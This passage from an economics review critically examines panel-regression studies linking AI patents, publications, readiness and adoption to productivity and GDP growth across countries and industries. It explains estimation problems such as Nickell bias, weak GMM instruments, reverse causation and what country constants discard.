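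The regression for all countries gives the opposite result. It also includes the patent variable multiplied by an indicator for advanced economies, so the 0.264 in the first row applies only to the less advanced ones. The coefficient on the product is −0.096, which leaves 0.168 for advanced economies. When Gonzales analyses the groups separately, the coefficient for advanced economies is instead four times as large as the one for the others. The joint regression assumes that income, investment and the shocks of each period affect both groups equally. The results change so much without that assumption that they are a weak basis for comparing rich and poor countries.

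### What a doubling of AI patents implies

The patent rate is in logarithms, so doubling it adds ln 2, or about 0.69. With the fixed-effects coefficient of 0.264, growth is 0.18 percentage points a year faster. The four estimates for all countries range from 0.12 to 0.19 points, and those for advanced economies from 0.15 to 0.25. Average growth in the data is 1.3% a year, so the effect would be substantial.

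The fixed-effects estimate looks too large for a technology that few firms were using. In 2021, two years after the panel ends, 8% of EU firms used AI. Executives in the four-country survey by Yotzov and colleagues credited AI with a productivity gain of 0.29% over three years, when about 70% of their firms used it. A doubling of patents was associated with a gain of 0.55% over three years in the fixed-effects estimate, almost twice as much.

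According to Parteka and Kordalska, OECD countries filed 34 times as many applications for AI patents in 2016 as in 1985. If the fixed-effects coefficient for advanced economies is right, an increase of that size would have added more than a percentage point to yearly growth. Instead, growth in output per hour in mature economies slowed from 2.1% a year in 2000–07 to 1.1% in 2011–19. Other forces could have hidden the gain, but only if they were very strong.

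The estimates for 1970–94 are more believable, since none differs from zero. Gonzales attributes this to the small number of observations, the scarcity of AI patents and the less advanced technology of the time. For 1995–2019, the GMM coefficient of 0.741 implies half a percentage point of extra growth a year for each doubling, which is hard to accept for a period when most firms had never used AI.

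Comparing AI patents with all patents raises another doubt. Gonzales ran the same regressions on total patents and found a fixed-effects coefficient of 0.131, half the one for AI, and took this as evidence that AI matters more than other inventions. But AI patents are only about 1% of all patents in the data. Taken literally, the coefficients imply that doubling AI patents would do twice as much for growth as doubling all patents, including the AI ones. Part of the gap may come from the different samples, which have 616 observations for AI and 1,140 for all patents. The more likely reason is that AI patents are a sign of something else fast-growing countries have, such as a strong electronics industry.

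### Why lagged income distorts short panels

Including past income biases the fixed-effects estimates. Suppose a country has five unexpectedly good years that also raise its income in later periods. Its average income over the whole sample rises. Fixed effects compare each period with that average, so the country's income before the good years looks unusually low. The regression attributes some of the growth from good luck to catching up from a low base.

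Economists call this the Nickell bias, after Stephen Nickell, who analysed it in 1981. It shrinks as the number of periods grows. If half of any deviation in a variable carries over to the next period, by Nickell's formula the estimate is only 17% with five periods per country, 34% with ten and 42% with twenty. Gonzales's main sample has about five observations per country.

The bias affects the AI coefficient because patents rise with income. In Gonzales's data, a country that was 10% richer had about 15% more AI patents per head in the following period, other things equal. If the regression exaggerates how much high income slows growth, it must also exaggerate the benefit of things that go with high income, including patents. When Gonzales adds country constants, the coefficient on past income falls from −0.44 to −1.87 and the one on AI patents rises from 0.18 to 0.26. The pooled regression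 ignores lasting differences between countries, which biases the income coefficient in the opposite direction, so the right value probably lies between the two estimates.

### How GMM uses earlier values as instruments

Anderson–Hsiao and GMM avoid the country average altogether. If income depends on its own past value, a country constant and a shock, subtracting one period's equation from the next gives

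$$y_{ct}-y_{c,t-1} = \rho\,(y_{c,t-1}-y_{c,t-2}) + (\varepsilon_{ct}-\varepsilon_{c,t-1})$$

The country constant has dropped out, but the shock ε from period *t*−1 is now on both sides of the equation, because it is part of income in that period. Anderson and Hsiao use income from period *t*−2 as an instrument for the change in income between *t*−2 and *t*−1. That income was fixed before the shock occurred, and it helps to predict the change. Difference GMM adds income from *t*−3, *t*−4 and so on, and treats patents the same way, with earlier patent counts as instruments for the recent change in patents. System GMM adds the original equation in levels, with earlier changes as instruments.

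The method assumes that earlier values affect current growth only through the variables in the regression. This assumption fails if shocks last several periods, or if firms file patents because they expect a boom.

The instruments must also predict the changes well, and past income often does not. Gonzales's GMM estimate implies that a country 10% richer grows 0.15 points a year more slowly. Five-year growth rates in the data have a standard deviation of 3.55 points, so past income predicts very little of the growth that follows. With instruments this weak, GMM estimates are imprecise and tend to be biased towards the fixed-effects estimates they were meant to correct. Gonzales's GMM and fixed-effects coefficients are close (0.275 and 0.264), but this is therefore only mild support for either. The 95% confidence interval for the GMM coefficient runs from about −0.02 to 0.57.

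Adding more instruments creates a different problem. With ten periods, GMM can form 36 instruments from a single variable and 180 from five variables, more than there are countries in the sample. Together they predict the explanatory variables almost perfectly, including the part that growth itself caused, so the bias returns. They also weaken the Sargan–Hansen test, which checks whether different instruments lead to similar estimates. A low p-value signals a problem, but with too many instruments it approaches 1 whether or not they are valid.

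Gonzales follows the economist David Roodman's advice to keep the number of instruments below the number of countries, and uses 65 for 122 countries. The sample of 53 advanced economies has 42 instruments, which Gonzales concedes is close to the limit. Another regression has 46 instruments for 65 countries and a p-value of 0.983, which is more worrying than reassuring. Gonzales also considered the explanatory power of the patent variable when choosing how many past values to use. Choosing a specification partly on that basis makes a significant result more likely even if patents have no real effect.

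### The study that found almost nothing

Parteka and Kordalska studied yearly growth in output per hour in 35 OECD countries and up to 28 others. They used patent data for 1985–2016 and counts of AI papers in scientific journals for 1998–2017. Their regressions include past productivity, growth in capital per worker, and a constant for each country and for each year.

For the OECD countries, Parteka and Kordalska estimate a coefficient of 0.003 on log AI patents per worker, with a standard error of 0.002. They measure growth as a fraction and Gonzales measures it in per cent, so their coefficient is 0.3 in Gonzales's units, slightly above the 0.264 that Gonzales reports as evidence that AI drives growth. In both studies, a doubling of patents is associated with about 0.2 percentage points of extra growth.

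Parteka and Kordalska then control for all patents per worker as a measure of general innovation, which Gonzales does not do. The AI coefficient falls to 0.002 in the OECD countries and to 0.000 in the full sample. Even so, the OECD estimate is consistent with anything from −0.1 to 0.4 points of growth per doubling. We cannot separate the effect of AI from that of other inventions with these data, so the result does not show that AI patents have no effect.

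The study also builds a patent stock that loses 15% of its value each year, on the assumption that knowledge lasts beyond the year of filing. This stock has no significant link with growth in the OECD countries, with or without controls for education, trade and regulation.

Parteka and Kordalska got a much larger estimate when they measured AI by publications instead of patents. Their strongest estimate for the OECD, which uses instrumental variables and controls for all publications, is 0.020, so a doubling of the publication stock is associated with 1.4 points of extra productivity growth a year. Publications per worker grew by about 8% a year, doubling roughly every nine years, while average growth in the OECD sample was only 2.5%. Parteka and Kordalska suggest that papers may capture wider kinds of AI innovation than patents do, but an effect this large more plausibly reflects rising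 research budgets in countries that were doing well for other reasons.

### Opposite results from the same data

Duarte, Freitas and Simões (2026), in *Economic Growth, AI Adoption and Human Capital Across the OECD*, took their patent and publication counts from Parteka and Kordalska but changed the outcome to GDP per head. They covered 35 OECD countries from 1995 to 2017. Their model separates the immediate effect of a change in AI patents from its long-run effect on the level of income, and they estimated it with both difference and system GMM.

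With difference GMM, patents have a positive effect and publications have none, the reverse of what Parteka and Kordalska found. A doubling of AI patents is associated with 4.4% higher GDP per head in the same year and about 8% higher in the long run. With system GMM, neither measure has a significant effect.

| Study | Countries and years | Outcome | Estimator | Growth that goes with a doubling of AI patents |
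|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gonzales | 122 countries, 1970–2019 | GDP per head | Fixed effects | 0.18 points a year |
| Parteka and Kordalska | OECD, 1985–2016 | Output per hour | Fixed effects | 0.2 points a year, not significant |
| Parteka and Kordalska, with a control for all patents | OECD and others, 1985–2016 | Output per hour | Fixed effects | About zero |
| Duarte and colleagues | OECD, 1995–2017 | GDP per head | Difference GMM | 4.4 points in the same year |
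| Duarte and colleagues | OECD, 1995–2017 | GDP per head | System GMM | −0.5 points in the same year, not significant |

Duarte and colleagues prefer difference GMM because it passes the usual tests, while system GMM fails or nearly fails some of them. But their difference GMM estimates imply that a country closes two thirds of the gap to its long-run income within a single year, whereas countries converge by less than 2% a year in Gonzales's GMM results. We would expect such an extreme speed if weak instruments had reintroduced the fixed-effects bias.

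The model also has a constant for each country but, unlike the models in the other two studies, none for each year. In the financial crisis of 2008–09, output fell across the OECD at the same time, and firms short of money had reason to postpone patent applications. Without year constants, a shared shock like this makes patents look as if they caused growth. One robustness check fits this explanation. When Duarte and colleagues add changes in trade as a share of GDP, which also fell sharply in the crisis, the effects of AI patents shrink by a quarter to a third and lose significance. When they assign patents to countries by inventor instead of owner, the effects also shrink but remain significant, the short-run one only at the 10% level.

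The results also depend on how many past years the model includes. With one more year of past changes, the short-run effect of AI patents is no longer significant, though a standard criterion for choosing between models favours the version without the extra year. Duarte and colleagues tested whether AI helps more in countries with a better-educated workforce. Nine of the twelve coefficients are not significant, and the other three do not all have the same sign.

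### Does growth cause patents?

All three studies face the objection that fast growth gives firms and governments more money for research, and the timing of the data makes this hard to rule out. Gonzales compares patents and growth within the same five years, so a patent from 2019 is used to help explain growth in 2015. Parteka and Kordalska compare them within the same year. They argue that a lag between patents and growth is unnecessary because patents appear in the records well after the invention. But they date each patent by its first filing, which they describe as close to the date of invention, so their argument applies better to publications.

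Gonzales's fixed-effects coefficient is 0.360 with yearly data and 0.264 with five-year periods. If AI inventions raised output, the five-year coefficient should be larger, because the effect would build up over several years as firms put the inventions to use. One would expect a stronger link in yearly data if firms file more patents in good times.

The difference between results for yearly patents and for the accumulated stock supports the same conclusion. When Duarte and colleagues replace yearly patents with the stock, the short-run effect is no longer significant, though the long-run one remains. They also describe a study by Kalai, Becha and Helali of 30 European countries for 2000–21, which found that a fall in AI patents harmed growth slightly more than a rise helped it. A year with few new patents doesn't remove existing technology, so it is hard to see why it would harm growth at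 all. A recession that reduced both patents and output would easily explain the finding.

As one defence, Parteka and Kordalska cite the economist Francesco Venturini's argument that a few global companies produce most digital technology, and that their patenting depends more on internal decisions than on any one country's economy. This weakens the case for reverse causation. But it also suggests that much of the benefit arises abroad, where these companies sell their products, and a regression of national growth on national patents would miss it.

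Parteka and Kordalska also use instruments, the simplest of which is the previous year's patent stock. It predicts the current stock very well because 85% of the stock carries over each year, but for the same reason it contains the effects of earlier booms. A second instrument, based on spending on engineering research, limits the OECD sample to 16 countries. Neither instrument gives a significant positive coefficient for patents in those countries.

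Gonzales's instrument is the number of scientific papers and other non-patent documents that a country's patents cite. The argument is that science raises output only once inventors turn it into technology, so cited papers should affect growth only through patents. But a country with twice as many patents will usually cite about twice as many papers, so anything that increases patenting, including an economic boom, also increases the instrument.

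The instrumented coefficient is 0.499 and significant only at the 10% level. Without the instrument, fixed effects give 0.668 for nearly the same sample of 65 countries and 0.264 for all 122, so the choice of countries changes the estimate more than the instrument does. In the 65-country sample, adding the product term gives a fixed-effects estimate of −0.075 for advanced economies, so AI patents have no positive link with growth there.

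### Other causes of growth, and inventing without using

Country constants remove only traits that do not change, such as a long tradition of engineering. When South Korea built up its electronics industry from the 1990s, it filed far more AI patents, and the same industry contributed to growth in other ways. Controlling for all patents, as Parteka and Kordalska do, removes some of this bias. It may also remove part of any true effect of AI, because AI patents and other patents tend to rise together.

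Gonzales's controls for investment and government spending have a similar drawback. Both are components of GDP, so their growth raises GDP growth almost by definition. If AI led firms to buy more computers, the investment control would absorb that part of AI's effect on growth.

Year constants in a patent panel remove global shocks, but they also remove the benefits of AI that reach all countries at once. If an American company invents a better translation system and firms everywhere use it, the regression captures only the extra growth in the United States, which could be small even if the technology is valuable. A country can also profit from selling AI to others while its own firms barely use it. Its growth and patents would then rise together, but this would not show whether AI makes the firms that adopt it more productive.

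Gonzales, like Parteka and Kordalska, treats patents as a sign of AI innovation, but Duarte and colleagues call the same kind of patent count "AI adoption", so their 8% is at most an estimate of what is associated with inventing more AI.

### Panels with adoption or readiness data

Wagan and Sidra (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of AI Research, Venture Capital Investment, and Adoption*, studied total factor productivity in 14 countries from 2013 to 2023, with country and year fixed effects. They compared venture capital, AI publications and the share of firms or industries using AI, and found that AI use contributed most to productivity.

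The data behind this finding are doubtful. Wagan and Sidra attribute their adoption rates to an "OECD database", but the EU enterprise survey first asked about AI in 2021 and the BTOS in 2023. Their sample also includes India, China, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which are not OECD members. They take productivity from the Penn World Table, a database of national accounts whose latest edition at the time ended in 2019. They also write that the "data is synthesized", which may only mean that they combined several sources but could mean that they generated some of the values. Until someone can check the underlying figures, the study is not usable evidence on adoption.

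*Labor in the Age of AI* (Kjosevski, Petkovski and Stojkov, 2027, forthcoming) covers a more recent period, 2019 to 2024, in the 27 EU countries. It regresses yearly growth in output per worker on an index of AI readiness and, using system GMM, finds a modest positive effect. Like the IMF's index, this one measures readiness rather than use.

The panel has at most six years per country, and two of them are the pandemic slump of 2020 and the rebound of 2021. Countries that depend on tourism fell further and recovered faster than others, and a constant for each year cannot remove that difference. Roodman's advice would also limit the regression to fewer than 27 instruments. Kjosevski and colleagues have at least eight explanatory variables, which leaves about three instruments for each. They unexpectedly found that trade openness goes with lower productivity growth, and they found no significant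 short-term effect of education. These results suggest that the period is too short and too unusual for the method.

Panels built on real survey data are even more limited. The EU enterprise survey skipped AI in 2022, so its four rounds of AI data give only two year-to-year changes per country, or 54 across the EU. A long difference from 2021 to 2025 gives 27 observations.

A rough calculation shows how large an effect would have to be for 27 observations to reveal it. Suppose that the rise in adoption differs between countries with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, and that yearly productivity growth differs by 1 point for reasons unrelated to AI. The standard error of the slope is then

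$$\frac{1}{7 \times \sqrt{27-2}} \approx 0.029$$

A country whose adoption rate rose 10 points more than another's would need to grow almost 0.6 points a year faster for the difference to be statistically significant. Executives in Yotzov and colleagues' study reported a gain of 0.29% over three years in a sample where 69% of firms used AI, which works out to about 0.014 points a year for 10 points of adoption. The smallest effect the country panel could detect is therefore about 40 times as large as the one the executives reported.

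## Country-by-industry studies of adoption and productivity

Economists who split each country into industries get far more than 27 observations from the same surveys and can include a constant for every country. Bick and colleagues ran a regression of this kind on European data.

### Growth and adoption in 29 European countries

The data cover the 27 EU members, Norway and Serbia. There are ten broad industries, from manufacturing and construction to information technology and administrative services. Some countries do not report every industry, so about 270 of the 290 possible cells remain, each of them one industry in one country. The regression is

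$$g_{ci} = \beta A_{ci} + \alpha_c + \gamma_i + \varepsilon_{ci}$$

Here *g* is the average yearly growth of output per worker over several years, and *A* is the share of firms that used AI for any purpose in early 2025. Bick and colleagues ran the regression for three periods. The 2015–19 period serves as a placebo test. AI can have had little effect in those years, so a sizeable slope would point to some other cause.

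They also repeated each regression without outliers (cells whose output per worker grew or shrank by more than 10% a year) and without the utilities industry, where productivity is especially volatile. An asterisk marks estimates that differ from zero at the 5% level.

| Period | All cells | Without outliers | Without utilities | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–19 (placebo) | 0.025 | 0.021 | 0.010 | 0.022 |
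| 2019–24 | 0.100* | 0.074 | 0.048 | 0.057 |
| 2022–24 | 0.259* | 0.108* | 0.146* | 0.124* |

A coefficient of 0.100 means that an adoption rate 10 percentage points higher is associated with 1 extra percentage point of growth a year, or 5 points over 2019–24. The lowest estimate for that period implies 2.4 extra points for the same difference in adoption. For 2022–24, the estimates imply 2.2 to 5.2 extra points over the two years.

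The largest estimate, 0.259, depends heavily on a few cells. Excluding the 25 outliers, 9% of the sample, lowers it to 0.108. Dropping observations because of their growth rates also tends to shrink a true slope, since it removes some of the growth the regression should explain. But AI is unlikely to have added anything like 10% a year to an industry's productivity by 2024, so the lower figure is more credible.

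Bick and colleagues write that they "do not establish causality" and advise caution because firms have used AI widely for only a short time. These coefficients come from the paper's April 2026 version.

### The estimates against reported time savings

The slopes are very large if they are read as causal effects. At the EU's 2025 adoption rate of 20%, a slope of 0.100 would mean that AI adds 2 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Even the lowest estimate for 2019–24 would mean almost 1 point. Output per hour in the euro area grew by 29% between 1995 and 2025, which is less than 0.9% a year from all causes.

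The implied gains for individual firms are just as hard to believe. If 10 more firms in every 100 use AI and the whole industry becomes 2% to 5% more productive, each adopter must have gained 20% to 50%, assuming that adopters are of average size. Adopters are usually larger, however. In the US, the 18% of firms that use AI employ 32% of workers, and at that ratio the gain per adopter falls to between about 12% and 29%. Customer support agents and programmers have achieved gains of that size in experiments, but only on particular tasks, not across everything a firm does.

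Workers report much smaller gains. In the seven-country worker survey, reported time savings from AI ranged from 1.0% of all working hours in France to 2.3% in the US, with the UK at 1.8%. AI users saved an average of 5.8% of their own hours, so a 10-percentage-point rise in worker adoption would save about 0.6% of an industry's hours. Even if all the saved time became extra output, the gain would be at most a quarter of the regression estimate.

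A regression on 270 noisy cells could not have detected an effect as small as the one workers report. Spread over five years, a gain of 0.6% implies a β of about 0.012, if each point of firm adoption corresponds to roughly one point of worker adoption. The p-value of 0.025 implies a standard error of about 0.045 for 2019–24, so an estimate must reach about 0.09 to be significant, seven times the size that workers' reports imply. If the workers are right, any significant coefficient from this regression for 2019–24 greatly overstates the effect.

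Random error in the adoption rates of single cells makes the comparison worse, because without it the slope would be steeper still.

### Adoption measured after the growth it should explain

Firms answered the adoption question in the first quarter of 2025, but the growth figures end in 2024. A firm that started using AI in January 2025 counts as an adopter even though its AI use cannot have raised its industry's productivity in 2024. The EU adoption rate rose from 13.5% to 20.0% between early 2024 and early 2025, so up to a third of the recorded adopters had started within the previous year, although the new item on the survey's list accounts for some of the rise.

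This order of events allows for reverse causation. An industry that does well in 2022–24 has money to spend on software in 2024, and its growth in 2015–19 has much less effect on that spending. The placebo test therefore cannot distinguish reverse causation from a true effect of AI, because both would produce a flat slope in the placebo years and a steep one just before the survey.

Researchers could reduce the problem by using the EU enterprise survey to regress growth in 2022–24 on adoption rates in 2021, which firms reported before that growth took place. The signal would be weaker, though, because only 7.7% of EU firms used AI in 2021 and few of today's tools existed.

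The placebo is also less reassuring than its small coefficient suggests. Its p-value of 0.481 implies a standard error of about 0.035, so the true slope for 2015–19 could be as high as 0.09, close to the estimate for 2019–24. The two slopes differ by 0.075, with a standard error of about 0.06 if the estimates are independent, so chance could easily produce the difference. The contrast between 2022–24 and the placebo is somewhat stronger, but it is significant at the 5% level only when all cells are included.

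Another weakness is that the placebo ends before the pandemic. Lockdowns affected hotels in Greece differently from hotels in Finland, and an industry constant removes only the effects shared by hotels in all countries. If the cells that did better during the pandemic were also the ones that later adopted AI, a placebo for 2015–19 would not reveal it.

The published coefficients allow a rough check on this. Growth over 2019–24 is the sum of growth over 2019–22 and 2022–24, so the slopes for total growth also add up if the cells are the same. The slope for annual growth is 0.100 over 2019–24, which gives 0.50 for the five years, and 0.259 over 2022–24, which gives 0.52 for the two years. That leaves about −0.02 for 2019–22, or −0.05 without utilities. Growth during the pandemic was therefore practically unrelated to later AI use, and the whole link comes from the two years after 2022.

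The timing is some evidence for an effect of AI, because OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022. But in the same years European industries were also adjusting to the jump in energy prices and to higher interest rates, and both affected some countries' industries far more than others. Only 8.1% of EU firms used AI in early 2023, so AI can be the explanation only if a small number of early adopters made large gains.

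### US industries

Bick and colleagues looked for the same link in the US, where productivity data run to the third quarter of 2025. The US has no comparable firm adoption rates by industry, so they used the share of workers who use generative AI. With only one country and one observation per industry, they could not include country or industry constants, so they subtracted each industry's average productivity growth in 2015–19 from its later growth.

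A 10-percentage-point increase in worker adoption is associated with 0.6 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year from the end of 2019, or 3.7 points in total. From the end of 2022, it is associated with 1.1 points of extra growth a year, or 2.9 points in total. Bick and colleagues consider this similar to the European result.

The similarity between the two slopes is weaker evidence than it looks, because the European slope is per percentage point of firm adoption and the American one is per percentage point of worker adoption. The US correlation, 0.49 for the longer period, is also based on few industries. The worker survey has 118 country-industry pairs in seven countries, or about 17 per country, and Bick and colleagues left out utilities. With 16 industries, the true correlation could be anywhere from zero to about 0.8.

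Subtracting the old trend also assumes that it would have continued. An industry that did unusually well before 2019 is compared with too high a baseline, and one that did unusually badly looks as if it has accelerated.

Bick and colleagues then apply the US slope to the 11-point gap in AI use between US workers (43%) and European workers (32%). That gap would be associated with about 4 points of additional US productivity growth since 2019. The reported time savings, 2.3% of hours in the US and 1.4% in Europe, suggest a difference of only about 0.9 points.

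The calculation also uses a slope estimated across industries to explain a gap between economies, which has other causes too. Demirer (2026), in *Discussion of "Mind the Gap"*, a comment on the paper at a Brookings conference in March 2026, reports that European firms' use of computing fell by 20% relative to that of US firms after the EU's data protection law took effect. The law could hold back both AI use and productivity in Europe. Its effect would cancel out when comparing industries within the US, but not when comparing the US with Europe.

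### Employment

Productivity per worker can rise because output grows or because employment falls. Bick and colleagues therefore repeated the European regressions with employment growth as the outcome. These coefficients seem to cover each whole period, not a single year.

| Period | All cells | Without outliers | Without utilities | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–19 (placebo) | 0.246* | 0.143 | 0.193 | 0.112 |
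| 2019–25 | −0.189 | −0.170 | −0.263 | −0.222 |
| 2022–25 | −0.056 | −0.130 | −0.044 | −0.106 |

None of the estimates after 2019 differs significantly from zero, and the US data show essentially no relation either. Bick and colleagues find no clear evidence of an effect on jobs.

In the placebo row, across all cells, adoption that is 10 points higher in 2025 is associated with about 2.5 points more employment growth in 2015–19, before generative AI existed. The link loses significance without the outliers or the utilities, but it suggests that industries now using a lot of AI already had different employment trends.

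Bick and colleagues subtracted the earlier trend for the US but not for Europe. If we subtract it, the European coefficient falls from about +0.06 per year before 2019 to −0.03 per year afterwards. If the two estimates are independent, that change is significant for all cells but just short of significance without outliers. Employment growth in high-adoption industries may therefore have slowed. AI is one possible reason, and another is that these industries had hired unusually many people before the pandemic.

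Slower hiring would also account for part of the productivity result. If employment in high-adoption cells grew 0.03 a year more slowly and output was unaffected, output per worker would grow 0.03 a year faster, almost a third of the estimate for 2019–24.

### Changes inside a cell

Country and industry constants do not control for factors specific to one industry in one country. Manufacturing is a single industry in these data. If Danish manufacturing shifts from furniture towards medicines, its output per worker rises even if no factory changes how it works, and medicine makers probably also use more AI. With only one observation per country-industry pair, the regression cannot include a constant for each pair.

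Cette and colleagues provide evidence on which traits matter here. They used the same survey and the same kinds of constants, but treated adoption as the outcome, not the cause. Their panel covers 15 EU countries, splits manufacturing into 13 industries and has 1,400 observations. They measured most of the explanatory variables before 2021 to limit reverse causation, so the results rest mainly on differences between the 350 cells.

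The table shows how many standard deviations adoption changes when a trait rises by one standard deviation. Adoption is measured by the index of seven AI technologies in the left column and by the share of firms that use at least three in the right column. Asterisks mark significance at the 5% level.

| Trait | Index of AI use | Firms with three or more technologies |
|---|---|---|
| ICT training and specialists | 0.22* | 0.20* |
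| Organisational capital | 0.19* | 0.18* |
| Share of workers aged 25–49 | 0.10 | 0.10* |
| Obstacles that firms report | −0.12* | −0.14* |
| Regulation in supplier industries | −0.10* | −0.08 |
| Strict job protection in industries with high staff turnover | −0.49* | −0.54* |

Organisational capital mostly reflects past investment in management skills. Regulation in supplier industries covers rules that limit competition in energy, transport, communications, retail and business services, weighted by how much each industry buys from those sectors.

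Several of these traits plausibly affect productivity without any AI. Better managers run more productive factories, and firms that pay too much for energy and telephone lines have less to spend on everything else. Cette and colleagues included country and industry constants, so their results concern the same differences in adoption that remain in the regression of Bick and colleagues, which controls for none of these traits.

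A rough calculation shows what one omitted trait can do. Suppose that, once the constants are in, adoption has a standard deviation of 5 points and a correlation of 0.2 with organisational capital. If one standard deviation of organisational capital adds half a point of growth a year, leaving it out raises the slope by

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{5} = 0.02$$

That is a fifth of the estimate for 2019–24. Several such traits together could explain much more, unless their effects offset one another.

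The placebo partly addresses this concern. Management quality changes slowly, so if it had raised growth by itself in 2019–24, it should also have done so in 2015–19, but the slope for that earlier period is small. The placebo cannot rule out this explanation if good managers mattered more after 2019, for example because they reorganised work faster when energy became expensive.

The differences between adopters and other firms have also changed. Cette and colleagues found that from 2021 to 2024, industries where more firms worried about cost, privacy or legal uncertainty used AI less. In 2025, lower use was instead associated with a lack of expertise or suitable data and with incompatible equipment. Well-organised data may have made an industry grow faster in 2025, and a test on 2015–19 would probably miss this effect.

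Regulation and job protection are questionable instruments for AI adoption because they can also affect productivity in other ways. Both predict adoption, and firms don't choose them, but rules that make electricity expensive affect the productivity of every firm that uses electricity, with or without AI.

Sadun (2026), in *Discussion of Mind the Gap*, also a comment at the Brookings conference, calls the paper the most internationally comparable picture of AI adoption so far. Sadun argues that economists still need to define what counts as adoption "from a productivity standpoint", and asks for harmonised panels that track adoption and productivity over time. Neither Sadun nor Demirer examines the productivity regression in detail. Demirer's slides list reasons why firms adopt AI, including market size and competitive pressure, both of which can also raise productivity directly. Demirer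 recommends studying differences within firms and within countries.

Sadun's account of how firms adopt generative AI fits poorly with a quick productivity gain. In this account, firms first spend time on experiments and reorganisation, which lowers measured productivity, and the benefits come later. Sadun expects this early dip to be steeper for generative AI because firms do not know in advance which tasks it suits. Industries with many new adopters should then have looked worse in 2022–24, not better. Workers who save time with a chatbot from the first day could explain part of the difference, but the gains they report are small.

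### Exposure multiplied by a country trait

Researchers can avoid reverse causation from growth to adoption by replacing adoption in the regression with a measure of how much each industry could use AI. They take this measure from one country and multiply it by a trait of each of the other countries.

The design goes back to a 1998 paper by Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales on finance and growth. They measured how much each US industry depends on outside finance, then tested whether the more dependent industries grow faster in countries with better financial markets. Because the measure of dependence comes from US data, growth in Italian textiles, for example, cannot have affected it.

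Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, a study for the Bank for International Settlements, applied the idea to generative AI in 56 economies and 16 industries. In simplified form, they estimated

$$g_{ci} = \beta\,(P_c \times E_i) + \theta S_{ci} + \alpha_c + \gamma_i + \varepsilon_{ci}$$

The outcome *g* is the growth of an industry's real value added from 2022 to 2023. *P* is the IMF's AI Preparedness Index, divided by its standard deviation, and *S* is the industry's share of the economy in 2022. *E* is the industry's exposure, which reflects how much AI could help with the abilities its occupations require. Finance, education and information are the most exposed industries, and agriculture, transport and construction the least.

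The estimate of β is 3.043, with a standard error of 1.394. Exposure is 5.695 at the 10th percentile of industries and 6.351 at the 90th. If a country's preparedness rises by one standard deviation, the growth gap between the two industries widens by

$$3.043 \times (6.351 - 5.695) \approx 2.0 \text{ points}$$

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 3.8 points.

Gambacorta and colleagues calculate that one standard deviation more preparedness is associated with about 16.5 points of extra growth in the less exposed industry and 18.5 in the more exposed one. Only the difference of about 2 points is meaningful, because both figures leave out the direct effect of preparedness on the whole economy, which the country constant absorbs. A 16-point gain in growth from better digital infrastructure would be implausible.

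Two points of growth in one year is also a lot for a technology that few firms were using yet. Prepared countries are mostly rich, so the product of preparedness and exposure is large for knowledge-intensive industries in rich countries. Anything that helped those industries in 2023, such as a late recovery from the pandemic, would raise β. Each of the index's four parts gives nearly the same coefficient, between 2.5 and 3.1, which suggests that they all capture some general trait such as income.

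Gambacorta and colleagues checked whether the use of industrial robots could also explain the result, and β stayed at 3.1. They had robot data for only seven industries and estimated the rest. A placebo test on the years before ChatGPT would have been more useful, but they don't report one. Preparedness and exposure change little over time, so their product could be tested against growth in 2017, when it should have had no effect.

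Exposure measures what AI could do in an industry, but neither exposure nor preparedness measures how much the industry uses AI. The slope therefore cannot show how much an additional adopter gains, even if the rest of the design is sound. The design also assumes that an industry is as exposed everywhere as it is in the US. A bank in Nepal, where preparedness is 0.35, may employ many clerks who handle cash and few analysts who write reports, so the US score probably overstates what AI can do there.

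Value added also differs from productivity. An industry that hires 5% more people and produces 5% more has grown without becoming more productive.

Gambacorta and colleagues use the estimates to simulate the effect on whole economies. They weight each industry's predicted gain by the industry's size and express the result relative to Cambodia, the country with the smallest gain. On average, advanced economies gain 0.6 points more than Cambodia, and emerging economies gain 0.4 points more. Luxembourg and Hong Kong gain the most because of their large financial sectors.

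The simulation gives every country the same rise in preparedness, so the 0.2-point gap comes only from differences in industry mix. The gap would probably be wider if Hong Kong and Singapore, which the study counts as emerging economies, were in the other group.

### What country constants discard

The simulation can rank countries but cannot measure how much any of them gained, because the country constants absorb gains that all industries share. The regression of European growth on adoption has the same limit. In an invented example, each point of an industry's own adoption adds 0.02 points to its growth, and each point of the national average adds another 0.05 points to every industry, for example because suppliers become cheaper. The country constants would absorb the 0.05-point effect.

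| Country and industry | Adoption | Growth from own adoption | Growth from national adoption | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North, software | 60% | 1.2 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| North, hotels | 20% | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| South, software | 20% | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| South, hotels | 0% | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With country and industry constants, the regression compares the gap between software and hotels in North with the same gap in the other country. The gap in adoption is 20 points larger in North, and the gap in growth is 0.4 points larger, so the slope is 0.02. But North's economy grows by 2.8 points at an average adoption rate of 40%, or 0.07 points for each point of adoption, so the regression misses more than two thirds of the effect.

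The bias can also go the other way. Suppose industries with AI win customers and skilled staff from the others, so that each point of national adoption takes 0.02 points from every industry. The slope is still 0.02, although the economy as a whole gains nothing. Researchers cannot tell from industry data alone which case applies.

Country constants also hide gains that cross borders. A Romanian factory that buys cheaper software or insurance from a country where AI is common benefits even if no Romanian firm uses AI. The constant absorbs the part of that benefit shared by all Romanian industries. The rest goes to the industries that import most, and it distorts the slope because the regression treats low adopters as unaffected by AI. Cheaper inputs make low adopters look more productive and shrink the slope, while competition from foreign adopters makes them look less productive and inflates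 it.

In *AI Meets Trade*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026), economists at the OECD and Harvard, give an idea of how large the gains through trade could be. They assumed that AI makes the tasks it can help with 30% more productive, an average from experiments, rather than estimating its effect from past growth. They then multiplied this by the share of such tasks in each industry and by the expected rise in adoption over ten years. For example, if half of an industry's tasks qualify and adoption rises by 40 percentage points, its productivity rises by 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 6%.

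They then fed these gains into a model of world trade with 76 economies and 45 industries, in which firms and households switch to cheaper suppliers as prices change. In the central scenario, AI adds between 0.1 and 0.95 points a year to real income per head in OECD countries. The top of that range is less than half the 2 points a year that the European slope of 0.100 implies at the 2025 adoption rate.

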